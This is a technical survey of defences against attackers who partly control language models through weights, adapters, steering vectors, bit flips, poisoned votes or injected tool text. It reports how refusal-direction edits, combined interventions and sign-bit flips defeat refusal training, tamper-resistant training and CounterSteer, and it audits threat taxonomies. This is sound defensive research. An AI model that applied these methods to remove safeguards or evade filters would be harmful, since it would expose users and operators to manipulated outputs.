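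Rollback is easy to build if the company keeps earlier versions, but it has to restore everything that changed. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) notes that restoring older external files doesn't undo training that has already changed the model's weights. Deciding when to roll back is harder. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that rolls back automatically when a model gets worse on a test. In one case, 17 new training examples lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system discarded the update. The experiments involved ordinary mistakes, not attackers.

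*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested automatic rollback on a model learning from a stream of claims that included lies. A simulated judge first decided which claims the model should learn, and a regression test then reversed any batch of updates that seemed to do damage. When the judge was right 70% of the time, rollback reduced the share of lies the model absorbed from 31% to 20%. But it reduced the share of new facts learned from 67% to 40%, so the model's new knowledge was no more reliable than without rollback.

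The test could detect a problem but not identify which claim caused it, so it discarded true and false claims together. The test reversed more than half of the batches even when the stream contained no false claims. The paper suggests that questions closely related to each new claim might work better than a fixed set, but it doesn't test this.

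## Which defences assume which attacker capabilities?

Hashes and attestation are meant to detect changed weights. Most other defences assume the weights are fixed, so their test results give a company little information about an attacker who can change the weights. In the table below, only signatures and attestation are based on cryptography. For the other ten defences, "guarantee" means only what tests support.

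| Defence | The attacker may control | Must stay out of reach | First added power that voids the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The words of a request | Embeddings, activations and weights | Sending embeddings instead of words |
| Input filters | Text that passes through the filter | Every other route into the model | Supplying an adapter |
| Adversarial training on prompts | Text similar to the training attacks | Embeddings, activations and weights | Sending embeddings instead of words |
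| Latent adversarial training | Text, and small changes to activations | Large changes to activations, and all weights | Setting a strong steering vector |
| Tamper-resistant training | Fine-tuning similar to the simulated attacks | Other ways of changing the weights | Editing the weights directly |
| Adapter scanning | The adapter | The scanner and its thresholds | Running the scanner before publishing |
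| Signatures | The download site | The publisher's private key, and the file after the check | Swapping the file after the check |
| Attestation | The server's storage | The hardware keys, the approved list and the loaded weights | Flipping bits in memory |
| Screening before updates | Text that the system might train on | The screen, and any unscreened training data | Testing messages against a copy of the screen |
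| Limits on feedback | Ratings from a few accounts | Other people's accounts | Opening many accounts |
| Rollback | The current weights | The saved versions, and the tests that trigger a rollback | Overwriting the saved versions |
| Output checks | The model's inputs and weights | The checker | Producing wrong answers that look ordinary |

Output checks assume less about the attacker's capabilities than most defences do, because they block a finished answer that looks harmful whether a prompt, an adapter or a flipped bit produced it. But they can stop only answers that look wrong by themselves. If a backdoored adapter makes the model omit one clause from a contract summary, the summary still reads normally, and the checker would need the contract to detect the omission.

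### Defences that take the weights as fixed

In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests and trains it to refuse, or to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The trained behaviour depends on the weights staying unchanged. Kuo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of requests, and it gave harmful answers to 5–13% of them. They then tried 96 versions of an edit that removes a refusal direction from the weights of a single layer, and the figure rose to 85–97%. They counted a request if any version worked, so a single edit would succeed on fewer requests. An attack that supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, without changing the weights, reached 10–20%.

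Adversarial training on prompts goes further. The developer searches for text that breaks the model and trains on what the search finds. In outline, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in X of L(θ; x′, y) ]

Here X is the set of texts an attacker might send, y is the answer the developer wants, and L is high when the model is unlikely to give that answer. The inner maximum finds the most damaging text, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights θ to withstand it. Because the attacker chooses only x′ and the developer alone chooses θ, a good result is no evidence of robustness to an attacker who can alter θ, and only weak evidence of robustness to text outside X.

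SecAlign fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions hidden in the documents and web pages it reads. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) applied it to gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models, and tested whether an attacker's content could be slipped into otherwise legitimate tool calls. The test used 24 wordings of the attack in each of 18 cases. On the original model, every case had at least one wording that worked, compared with only one case on the SecAlign version. The wordings came from the same families used in SecAlign's training, so the test measured resistance only to those families.

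An input filter is usually a separate classifier that reads text before the model does. Russinovich tested several on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks while attackers plant instructions in the text its tools return. A filter called PromptGuard-2 cut the attacker's success rate from 48% to about 20% with no measurable harm to ordinary tasks. An attacker who rewrote each planted text several times after seeing the results succeeded 53% of the time against this filter and 67% of the time without one. Nearly all of that 53% came from the attacker's starting wordings rather than from rewriting. Two stricter filters held the same attacker to 15% and 17%, but the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell to 47% and 58% of normal.

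A filter that looks for instructions can also miss an attack that contains none. In Russinovich's banking tasks, the successful attack was a false line on a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay.

For attacks on weights, a filter's position matters more than its accuracy. Even a perfect input filter can't detect an attack by an adapter's publisher or a tenant who flips bits, because neither sends the model any text.

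### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) extends the attacker's assumed powers to the activations. During training, a simulated attacker can add a vector δ to the activations at a chosen layer, as long as the length of δ stays within a limit ε. The developer's aim becomes

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

where f is the part of the model up to the chosen layer, g is the rest, and both use the weights θ.

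Each training step contains an inner and an outer optimisation. In the inner optimisation, the developer holds the weights fixed and adjusts δ to make the unwanted answer more likely, shortening δ whenever its length exceeds ε. O'Brien and colleagues made four such adjustments and attacked six layers. In the outer optimisation, the developer holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to make the model give the right answer anyway. The finished model runs normally, without δ.

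Latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't require the developer to have an example of every prompt that might cause a failure, because a change to the activations can put the model into a state that some undiscovered prompt would also produce. According to Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, LAT is among the most effective defences against adversarial attacks, but it can make a model less useful and needs large sets of harmful prompts. Their variant trains on only 66 statements from personality research. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a simpler relative of LAT that adds random vectors, which avoids the inner optimisation needed to find damaging ones.

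In principle, some protection should carry over to weight changes. A change ΔW to a layer's weights shifts its output by ΔWx, where x is the layer's input. If that shift is shorter than ε for every input, the simulated attacker could have made it, and a perfectly trained model would withstand it. But fine-tuning has no such limit, and a single flipped exponent bit can shift one output by thousands. Fine-tuning also changes g, which the inner optimisation holds fixed. Even within the limit, the trained model may fail, because four steps of search are unlikely to find the worst δ.

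Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that latent adversarial training (LAT) adds little resistance to tampering in practice. Che and colleagues tested one unlearning method with and without LAT. The best tampering attack raised accuracy on a biology test from 26% to 57% without LAT and from 32% to 64% with it, so the attacker gained about as much either way. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding LAT to circuit breaking made little difference overall, though it helped against some prompt attacks. Further training on Wikipedia text undid the safeguard with or without LAT. However, they cite a 2024 study in which LAT modestly improved resistance to tampering.

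Hossain and colleagues successfully tampered with 21 models, including a LAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They credit two other defences with partial improvements, but not LAT.

LAT may even make one kind of weight edit easier. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from the activations of three versions of Llama 2 7B, which can also be done by editing the weights. Afterwards, the version with ordinary refusal training refused 20% of harmful requests, the LAT version refused 17%, and a version trained against changes to its input embeddings refused 38%. The difference between 17% and 20% could be due to chance, but the third version's advantage is too large for that.

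Abbas and colleagues also found that LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for 74% of the variation in that difference, compared with 54% in the original model. A more concentrated difference is easier to remove, which may explain why LAT didn't help. However, the test was harsh because the real attack changed every layer, while the simulated attacker in training had changed only the fourth.

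### Direct edits against tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training assumes the attacker can change the weights, but usually only by fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues got past it by removing the refusals directly.

SEAM, one of the defences tested, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Its training pushes the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers in opposite directions, so that each fine-tuning step towards harmful answers makes ordinary ones worse. An attacker who edits the weights directly takes no fine-tuning steps. The same one-layer edit raised the attack success rate on an 8-billion-parameter SEAM model from 2% to 73% on one set of requests. TAR, another defence, did better on that set, where the rate rose from 5% to 26%, but on another set it rose from 4% to 62%.

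Researchers can miss this gap even when they test adaptive attackers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tested PATCHER against four categories of adaptive attack, but all four were still forms of fine-tuning, with changes to the settings, loss, pipeline or strategy. Kuo and colleagues added the direct edit to the defender's simulated attacks, but this reduced the edit's success by only 10–20%.

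### CounterSteer's threat model

CounterSteer, the defence that Russinovich proposes, is a good example of how to state assumptions. It protects agents from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent's tools return. The developer compares activations from cases where the model follows planted instructions with activations from cases where it resists them, and averages the difference to get a direction d. Whenever the model reads a tool result, the server replaces each activation vector h at a few layers with

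h′ = ‖h‖ (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here α is the strength of the defence and σ is the usual spread of activations along d. The rescaling keeps the vector's length unchanged. On five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, CounterSteer reduced attackers' success rate on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–8%.

The attacker in Russinovich's threat model controls the text that tools return, but not the user's request, the system's instructions, the tool definitions or the server. The attacker may know everything about the defence, including d. The attacker may try to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice (tool hijacking) or put the attacker's content into a call that the user wanted (parameter manipulation). If a user tells the agent to follow whatever a document instructs, any resulting harm is explicitly outside the defence's scope.

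Russinovich tested three attackers with increasing knowledge on gpt-oss-20b. The last two columns give the number of test cases in which each attack succeeded.

| What the attacker can do | Goal | No defence | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send attacks and see the results | Tool hijacking | Not tested | 3 of 18 |
| Send attacks and see the results | Parameter manipulation | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
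| Rebuild the defence from its published recipe | Tool hijacking | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Use the exact vector and strength | Tool hijacking | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

The three attackers faced different test cases and used different methods, so the results don't show that attackers do worse the more they know. The attacker who could only send queries tried many wordings, while the other two used gradients to find a string to add to a fixed wording. Someone with the exact vector could also try many wordings, so on the same cases they should do at least as well as the querying attacker. The 2 in 52 therefore measures one kind of attack and isn't an upper limit.

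Russinovich also used the exact vector to attempt parameter manipulation. This succeeded in one of 52 cases, no better than a plain attack. The paper doesn't present this result as evidence of robustness, because the attack tried to force an immediate tool call, whereas the model had reasoned first in all 306 real compromises examined.

All three attackers act only through text and cannot change d, α, the model's weights or the server's record of which text came from a tool. The paper's measurements suggest that the defence relies heavily on these limits. Reversing the vector's sign in Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 14% to 56%. In gpt-oss-20b, reducing the strength by a fifth raised the success rate of parameter manipulation from 10% to 60% on one set of 52 cases. If a server stores the strength as a floating-point number, a tenant who flipped its sign bit would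 reverse the vector and make attacks more likely to succeed.

An update to the weights might also weaken CounterSteer without changing the vector. The developer has to fit d separately to each model, and Russinovich didn't test whether it still works after the model changes.

### When an attacker has two capabilities

Suppose a company tests its model against 100 adapters and 100 steering vectors, one at a time, and the model withstands them all. An attacker who controls both the adapter and the steering vector can combine them in 10,000 ways, and the company's 200 tests don't cover those combinations.

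An attacker can succeed by combining two interventions that would each fail alone. For example, a model might refuse a request as long as some internal score stays above zero, and a particular harmful request might score 1. An adapter that lowers the score by 0.7 wouldn't stop the refusal, and neither would a steering vector that lowers it by 0.7. Together they would lower it to −0.4, and the model would comply.

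Kuo and colleagues' results for a 3-billion-parameter SEAM model fit this picture. Supplying the opening words of an answer succeeded on 20% of requests, editing one layer succeeded on 41%, and doing both succeeded on 80%. If the two attacks had worked independently, the combination would have reached

1 − (0.80 × 0.59) = 53%

Combining attacks doesn't always help. Against the TAR model of the same size, the edit alone succeeded on 22% of requests and the other attack alone on 3%, but the two together succeeded on only 13%. An attacker with both capabilities could still use the edit alone, so a second capability never makes an attacker weaker.

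An attacker can also use one capability to disable the defence against another. O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with circuit breaking, but this failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and gave it a passage containing the missing knowledge. Fine-tuning had probably disabled the circuit breaking that would otherwise have stopped the model from using the passage.

A company should therefore list everything one person can do from a given position before testing. In the running example, an ordinary customer can write prompts, set the steering strength, upload documents that change the session's weights, and rate answers. These four capabilities form six pairs, and testing each feature by itself covers none of them.

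### An audit of the running example

For each part of the service, the table lists one attacker, one assumption, and the easiest check that could disprove the assumption.

| Component | Attacker | Assumption | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored base weights | Someone with an engineer's password | Nobody has altered the file since the company rounded the weights | Compare the file's hash with one recorded on a separate machine |
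| Weights in memory | Another tenant | Tenants can't flip bits in each other's data | Ask whether tenants share a GPU, and read its error-correction setting |
| Weight-update command | Anyone who can reach the server | Only the deployment system can send new weights | Try to reach the command from a customer's connection |
| Third-party adapter | Its publisher | Tests of the adapter apply to the model as served | Run the same labelled documents on the rounded and unrounded base |
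| Steering feature | A customer | No permitted strength weakens refusals | Send 100 harmful requests at several strengths |
| Session updates | The author of a web page | A page can't affect later sessions | Put an invented fact on a test page, then ask about it in a new session |
| Feedback adapter | A user with several accounts | No small group supplies much of the feedback | Count the ratings from each account |

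The first three checks and the count of ratings don't require running the model, so the company could do them in an afternoon. Failing any check is informative, but passing one often leaves many attacks possible. Error correction can miss an occasional bit flip even when it is on, as GPUThor showed. Comparing the rounded and unrounded models can reveal an adapter that exploits rounding, but not one triggered by a secret phrase.

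If none of 100 harmful requests succeeds at a given strength in the steering check, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

The invented fact tests only whether the system discards its updates. If the model reproduces the fact in a new session, the system failed to discard an update. With little extra work, the company could also test whether a page can mislead the user who is still in the session, by removing the page from the prompt, asking about the fact again, and then asking about unrelated subjects.

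Counting votes per account would expose someone who cast 200 of the week's 2,000 votes from one account, but not if they cast five votes from each of 40 accounts. A better test would be to retrain the weekly adapter without a suspicious group of votes and compare the two versions' answers, but that doubles the amount of training.

To test a customer's combined powers, the company could repeat the 100 harmful requests with steering at full strength, in sessions that have already trained on long uploaded documents. The test should include documents written to weaken refusals, since harmless ones are unlikely to reveal the problem. The company would have to repeat it before each weekly release of the feedback adapter.

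## Where do existing threat taxonomies fall short?

A company listing its possible attackers will probably start from a published threat taxonomy. The main taxonomies have clear categories for malicious prompts, poisoned training data and stolen models, but they are less precise about attackers who can change a model's weights only in restricted ways.

### NIST's list of capabilities

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. As of December 2026, NIST's web page for the taxonomy mentions no newer edition.

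For predictive AI, which classifies things or estimates values, the taxonomy has six capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the inputs or the source code, or may be able to send queries. The remaining item, "label limit", is really a restriction, because it describes an attacker who can't choose the labels on training examples. The list for generative AI, which includes language models, has four capabilities:

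| Capability | What the attacker can do | Main attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training examples | Data poisoning |
| Query access | Send queries to the model | Prompt injection, extraction of the prompt or the model |
| Resource control | Change documents or web pages that the model reads while in use | Indirect prompt injection |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Model poisoning, fine-tuning that removes safeguards |

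Vassilev and colleagues give public fine-tuning services and open weights as examples of model control. The category therefore includes a customer who can only upload training examples, someone who rewrites their own copy of an open-weight model, and a tenant who flips one bit in a copy that everyone shares. A defence that stops one of these attackers may be useless against the others.

The taxonomy places model poisoning at the training stage. Its glossary defines poisoning as interference with a model during training, and model poisoning as poisoning through model control. The attacks it lists against generative models already in use work mainly through queries or outside text that the model reads. The taxonomy therefore includes the capability of the tenant who flips a bit, but no matching attack. The glossary defines Rowhammer as a way to infer secrets stored in memory, and the main text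 mentions it only as a way to steal a model. These entries cover using memory faults to read weights, but not to change them.

The training stage is a better fit for systems that keep learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues describe real poisoning attacks, including one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and that Microsoft withdrew within a day. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. If "training" includes updates to a live system, planted votes and hostile chats count as training-stage attacks. But the same label then covers both an update that lasts for one conversation and an update that reaches every customer.

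NIST ties resource control to indirect prompt injection, which creates a different problem. The assistant in the running example puts a retrieved web page into its prompt and also trains on it. Whoever wrote the page therefore gains both resource control and training data control, perhaps without knowing it. A company that followed NIST's list might test whether the page can mislead the model while its text is in the prompt, but not what remains in the weights after the text is gone.

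The generative list also doesn't distinguish people who write training text from people who only rate it. Elsewhere, the taxonomy calls poisoning "label flipping" when the attacker can change only the labels on training examples. A user who plants votes is similarly limited, since they can rate answers but not write them.

In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues do not treat the size of a change, how long it lasts or whom it affects as separate dimensions, though they mention these when describing particular attacks. For example, they discuss backdoors in federated learning, where many devices train one model together. Most of these backdoors fade if the attackers stop taking part, but they last longer in parameters that the model rarely uses.

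Some of the gaps are deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and say it isn't exhaustive. More than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024, so no short taxonomy could include everything. Vassilev and colleagues also rely on other taxonomies to cover attacks that resemble ordinary cyberattacks, including attacks on the platform that runs the model, so a bit flip may be outside their scope. They warn that a model can seem harmless at full precision and become harmful after quantization, but they don't give this attack its own category.

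Existing taxonomies already distinguish degrees of query access, such as whether an attacker can adjust how a model samples its answers or see the probabilities behind them. They could distinguish degrees of model control too. Whether an attacker can set one vector or every weight seems at least as important as whether they can see an answer's probabilities.

### ATLAS, OWASP and RAND

*ATLAS* (2026), from the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and groups them under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each step. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, such as gaining initial access, stealing passwords and avoiding detection. This structure works well for describing how an attack unfolds, and an analyst can assign several techniques to one incident.

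MITRE ATLAS covers direct changes to a model under *Manipulate AI Model*, which describes the result as "a persistent change in the system". In ATLAS, persistence means keeping access across restarts and similar interruptions. This description doesn't fit a bit flip, which disappears when the server reloads the model, or a session adapter, which disappears when the session ends.

A narrower MITRE entry, *Poison AI Model*, covers editing weights directly, training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning, so an analyst who uses only this entry doesn't record whether the attacker could write to the weights. MITRE's *Modify AI Model Architecture* is more precise and covers operations or whole networks that an attacker adds to a model's computation graph, so ShadowLogic fits it well.

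Two more entries cover what an attacker supplies. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers uploading a malicious model to a public hub, and its *Poison Training Data* covers changing training examples or their labels. MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, which has pages for all five entries but doesn't yet link the attacks to the files or components they affect, or to any defences.

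OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, publishes separate short lists of major risks for language-model applications, machine learning and programming interfaces. RAND's *Security Controls Related to Model Weights* matches 19 controls to the risks on these lists that they are meant to reduce. It matches 16 of the controls to model theft but only four to model poisoning. Regular backups are matched to theft and supply-chain attacks, but not to poisoning. This seems backwards, because a backup can restore an altered model but can't undo a theft. The imbalance between theft and poisoning may reflect RAND's choices more than OWASP's lists.

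RAND's category of model manipulation combines reading a model with writing to it, since it includes any attacker who "alters, replaces, or steals" a model. RAND rates the whole category as moderate in difficulty and high in consequence. Those ratings can't suit every attack in it, because overwriting a file with a stolen password, using another program to flip chosen bits, and copying the weights require very different skills and do different kinds of harm. The category does explicitly include a model's configuration and the environment it runs in, so it could cover steering vectors and memory faults.

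### Five cases in four taxonomies

Five attacks from earlier sections are a useful test of these categories: a steering bundle whose formatting vector also weakens refusal, an adapter that misbehaves only when the base model's weights are rounded, a hostile chat that trains a session's adapter, votes that plant false statements, and a flipped bit in a server's memory.

The table gives the closest category for each attack. None of the four organisations has classified these cases, so the choices are judgements based on the categories. "Forced" means an important part of the definition doesn't fit. The OWASP column relies only on category names from the older edition that RAND cites, so the current edition may group the cases differently. The last column shows only whether a case fits model manipulation, one of several categories that RAND uses.

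| Case | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP | RAND's model manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned steering bundle | Model poisoning (forced) | Publish Poisoned Models (forced) | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Fits |
| Quantization-dependent adapter | Model poisoning | Publish Poisoned Models | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Fits |
| Chat that trains a session adapter | Fine-tuning circumvention (forced) | Poison AI Model (forced) | Training Data Poisoning | Forced |
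| Planted votes | Data poisoning | Poison Training Data | Training Data Poisoning | Forced |
| Bit flip | Model poisoning (forced) | Poison AI Model (forced) | Model Poisoning | Fits |

The steering bundle is hard to classify under NIST and ATLAS because their definitions are about models. The publisher releases a vector, and the victim's weights stay the same. One could argue that the bundle poisons the model, since adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias. But someone looking up steering vectors would have to know about this equivalence to find the right entry.

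NIST uses "fine-tuning circumvention" to mean fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards. The term describes the result of the hostile chat well, but NIST lists it under model control, and the attacker in the chat can only send messages. The term also has no identifier in NIST's index, so a company that built a checklist from the index would miss it.

Planted votes fit the existing taxonomies best, as a form of data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues say that data poisoning can affect training on human feedback, and the ATLAS entry on training data includes changes to labels. That entry also mentions a trigger that activates the damage later, which planted votes don't need, but this is a minor mismatch. Votes and chats fit poorly under model manipulation because the attacker never gets access to the model, and the company's own training changes the weights.

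Even when a threat fits a category well, the category may not help a company decide what to do. OWASP's supply-chain category covers both the bundle and the adapter, but it might lead a company to check their signatures instead of testing how they behave.

### An audit of attacks and benchmarks

Taxonomies also influence which attacks researchers test. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) checked whether public benchmarks cover the known attacks on language models. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers in a security database. Merging different names for the same attack left 2,521 distinct attacks.

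One taxonomy of these attacks has 507 entries, 106 of which are possible attacks that none of the surveyed papers mentioned. It places each entry in a grid of four targets, such as bypassing safety training and disrupting the service, and six techniques, such as obfuscation and indirect injection.

The three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered at most six of the 24 cells, and three others added none. None of them tested attacks that disrupt a service or attacks on a model's internals. The omission of attacks on internals matters for partial control. Iyer and colleagues cite Wang and Shu, who used steering vectors to reduce a Vicuna model's refusal rate from 82% to 2%.

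The benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells (25%), but those six contain about 80% of the entries. The benchmarks therefore cover the kinds of attack that researchers study most and leave out less-studied kinds.

An empty cell in the grid is weak evidence that nobody has studied an attack. Each entry can occupy only one cell, so an attack that belongs in two will be missing from one of them. The cell for stealing information through indirect injection contains none of the 507 entries, even though InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test it. Iyer and colleagues also say that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but their own table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, including this one.

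Iyer and colleagues cover only inference-time attacks, which they define as attacks that work through a model's input while the model is in use and need no access to its weights or training pipeline. They left 414 training-phase attack types out of the taxonomy and the grid but included them in the released data. The number missing is probably higher, because they also instructed Gemini to reject training-phase attacks.

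This is a reasonable limit for a study of prompts, but it divides partial control oddly. The taxonomy excludes the quantization-dependent adapter and planted votes, although both change the answers users receive, but includes activation steering, which requires access to the model's internals. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that including such attacks conflicts with their definition, and say they kept them because they happen during inference. Six entries need access to weights or hardware, and a bit flip might fit the one that involves physical hardware.

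The hostile chat is the hardest case to place. It meets the written definition because the attacker only sends messages to a model in use, but it works by training the model, which the extraction rules exclude. Reviews of both inference-time attacks and training attacks could leave it out, the former because it involves training and the latter because it happens in a live service.

### The cost of finer categories

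Adding categories for all these cases would make a taxonomy harder to use, and the audit gives some evidence of this. Iyer and colleagues had a second AI model reclassify 200 attacks. It agreed with the original classification on the target for 94.5% of them, but on the exact cell for only 80.5%. In a separate test, human annotators agreed on the cell 86% of the time. With hundreds of categories, two companies might well classify the same incident differently. Inconsistent names are already common; for example, the prompt attack GCG appears under 29 names across 376 papers.

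NIST and MITRE have tried to make detailed taxonomies easier to navigate. In slides about the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, NIST presents its new index as a way to make references to attacks precise and the document easier to read. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. The team also added a maturity filter, which uses labels such as "feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized" to help users concentrate on the best-established threats.

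The maturity label is a good template for recording partial control because it adds information to existing entries without creating new ones. People might also disagree less about a factual field, such as whether a change survives a restart, than about which of six overlapping techniques applies, though nobody seems to have tested this for attacks on weights.

### A proposal for two extra fields

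The following proposal is this reference's own. Two fields are enough to separate the five cases. The first records what would end the change if nobody noticed the attack, which can be ordinary use (a customer turns off a setting or a session ends), a restart that reloads the model from a clean file, or nothing. The second records whether the attacker calculates the change in advance or the system calculates it from the attacker's text or ratings.

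| Case | What ends the change if nobody notices it | Who computes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned steering bundle | Ordinary use | Attacker |
| Quantization-dependent adapter | Nothing | Attacker |
| Chat that trains a session adapter | Ordinary use | System |
| Planted votes | Nothing | System |
| Bit flip | Restart | Attacker |

The bundle counts as the attacker's computation even if a user recomputes the vector, because the publisher chose the texts behind it.

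A single field used without the existing categories would need at least five values, which would amount to a new list of categories. Two yes-or-no fields would allow only four combinations. The proposed fields allow six, and the unused combination describes an update the system makes to the weights in memory but never saves.

Adding the field on what ends a change to the categories in the earlier table is enough to separate all five cases for NIST, ATLAS and OWASP. Separating them under RAND's single category takes both fields. Recording who computes the change would also help where one entry combines direct edits with poisoned data, as *Poison AI Model* does.

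Both answers affect the choice of defence. The first shows whether regular reloading is enough or the company needs saved versions to restore. The second shows whether the company may have a finished component to test in advance, such as a bundle or an adapter, or can only check text, ratings and updates as they arrive.

The answers depend on the service as well as the attack. If a company applied the poisoned vector to every request, ordinary use would no longer end the change, and the bundle would have the same answers as the adapter. MITRE could therefore list only typical answers in ATLAS. Each company would have to check its own system and record who is affected, which isn't needed to tell these cases apart but largely determines how much harm they do. It would also have to note which version of the model it tested, because neither field shows that the adapter misbehaves only on a rounded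 model.
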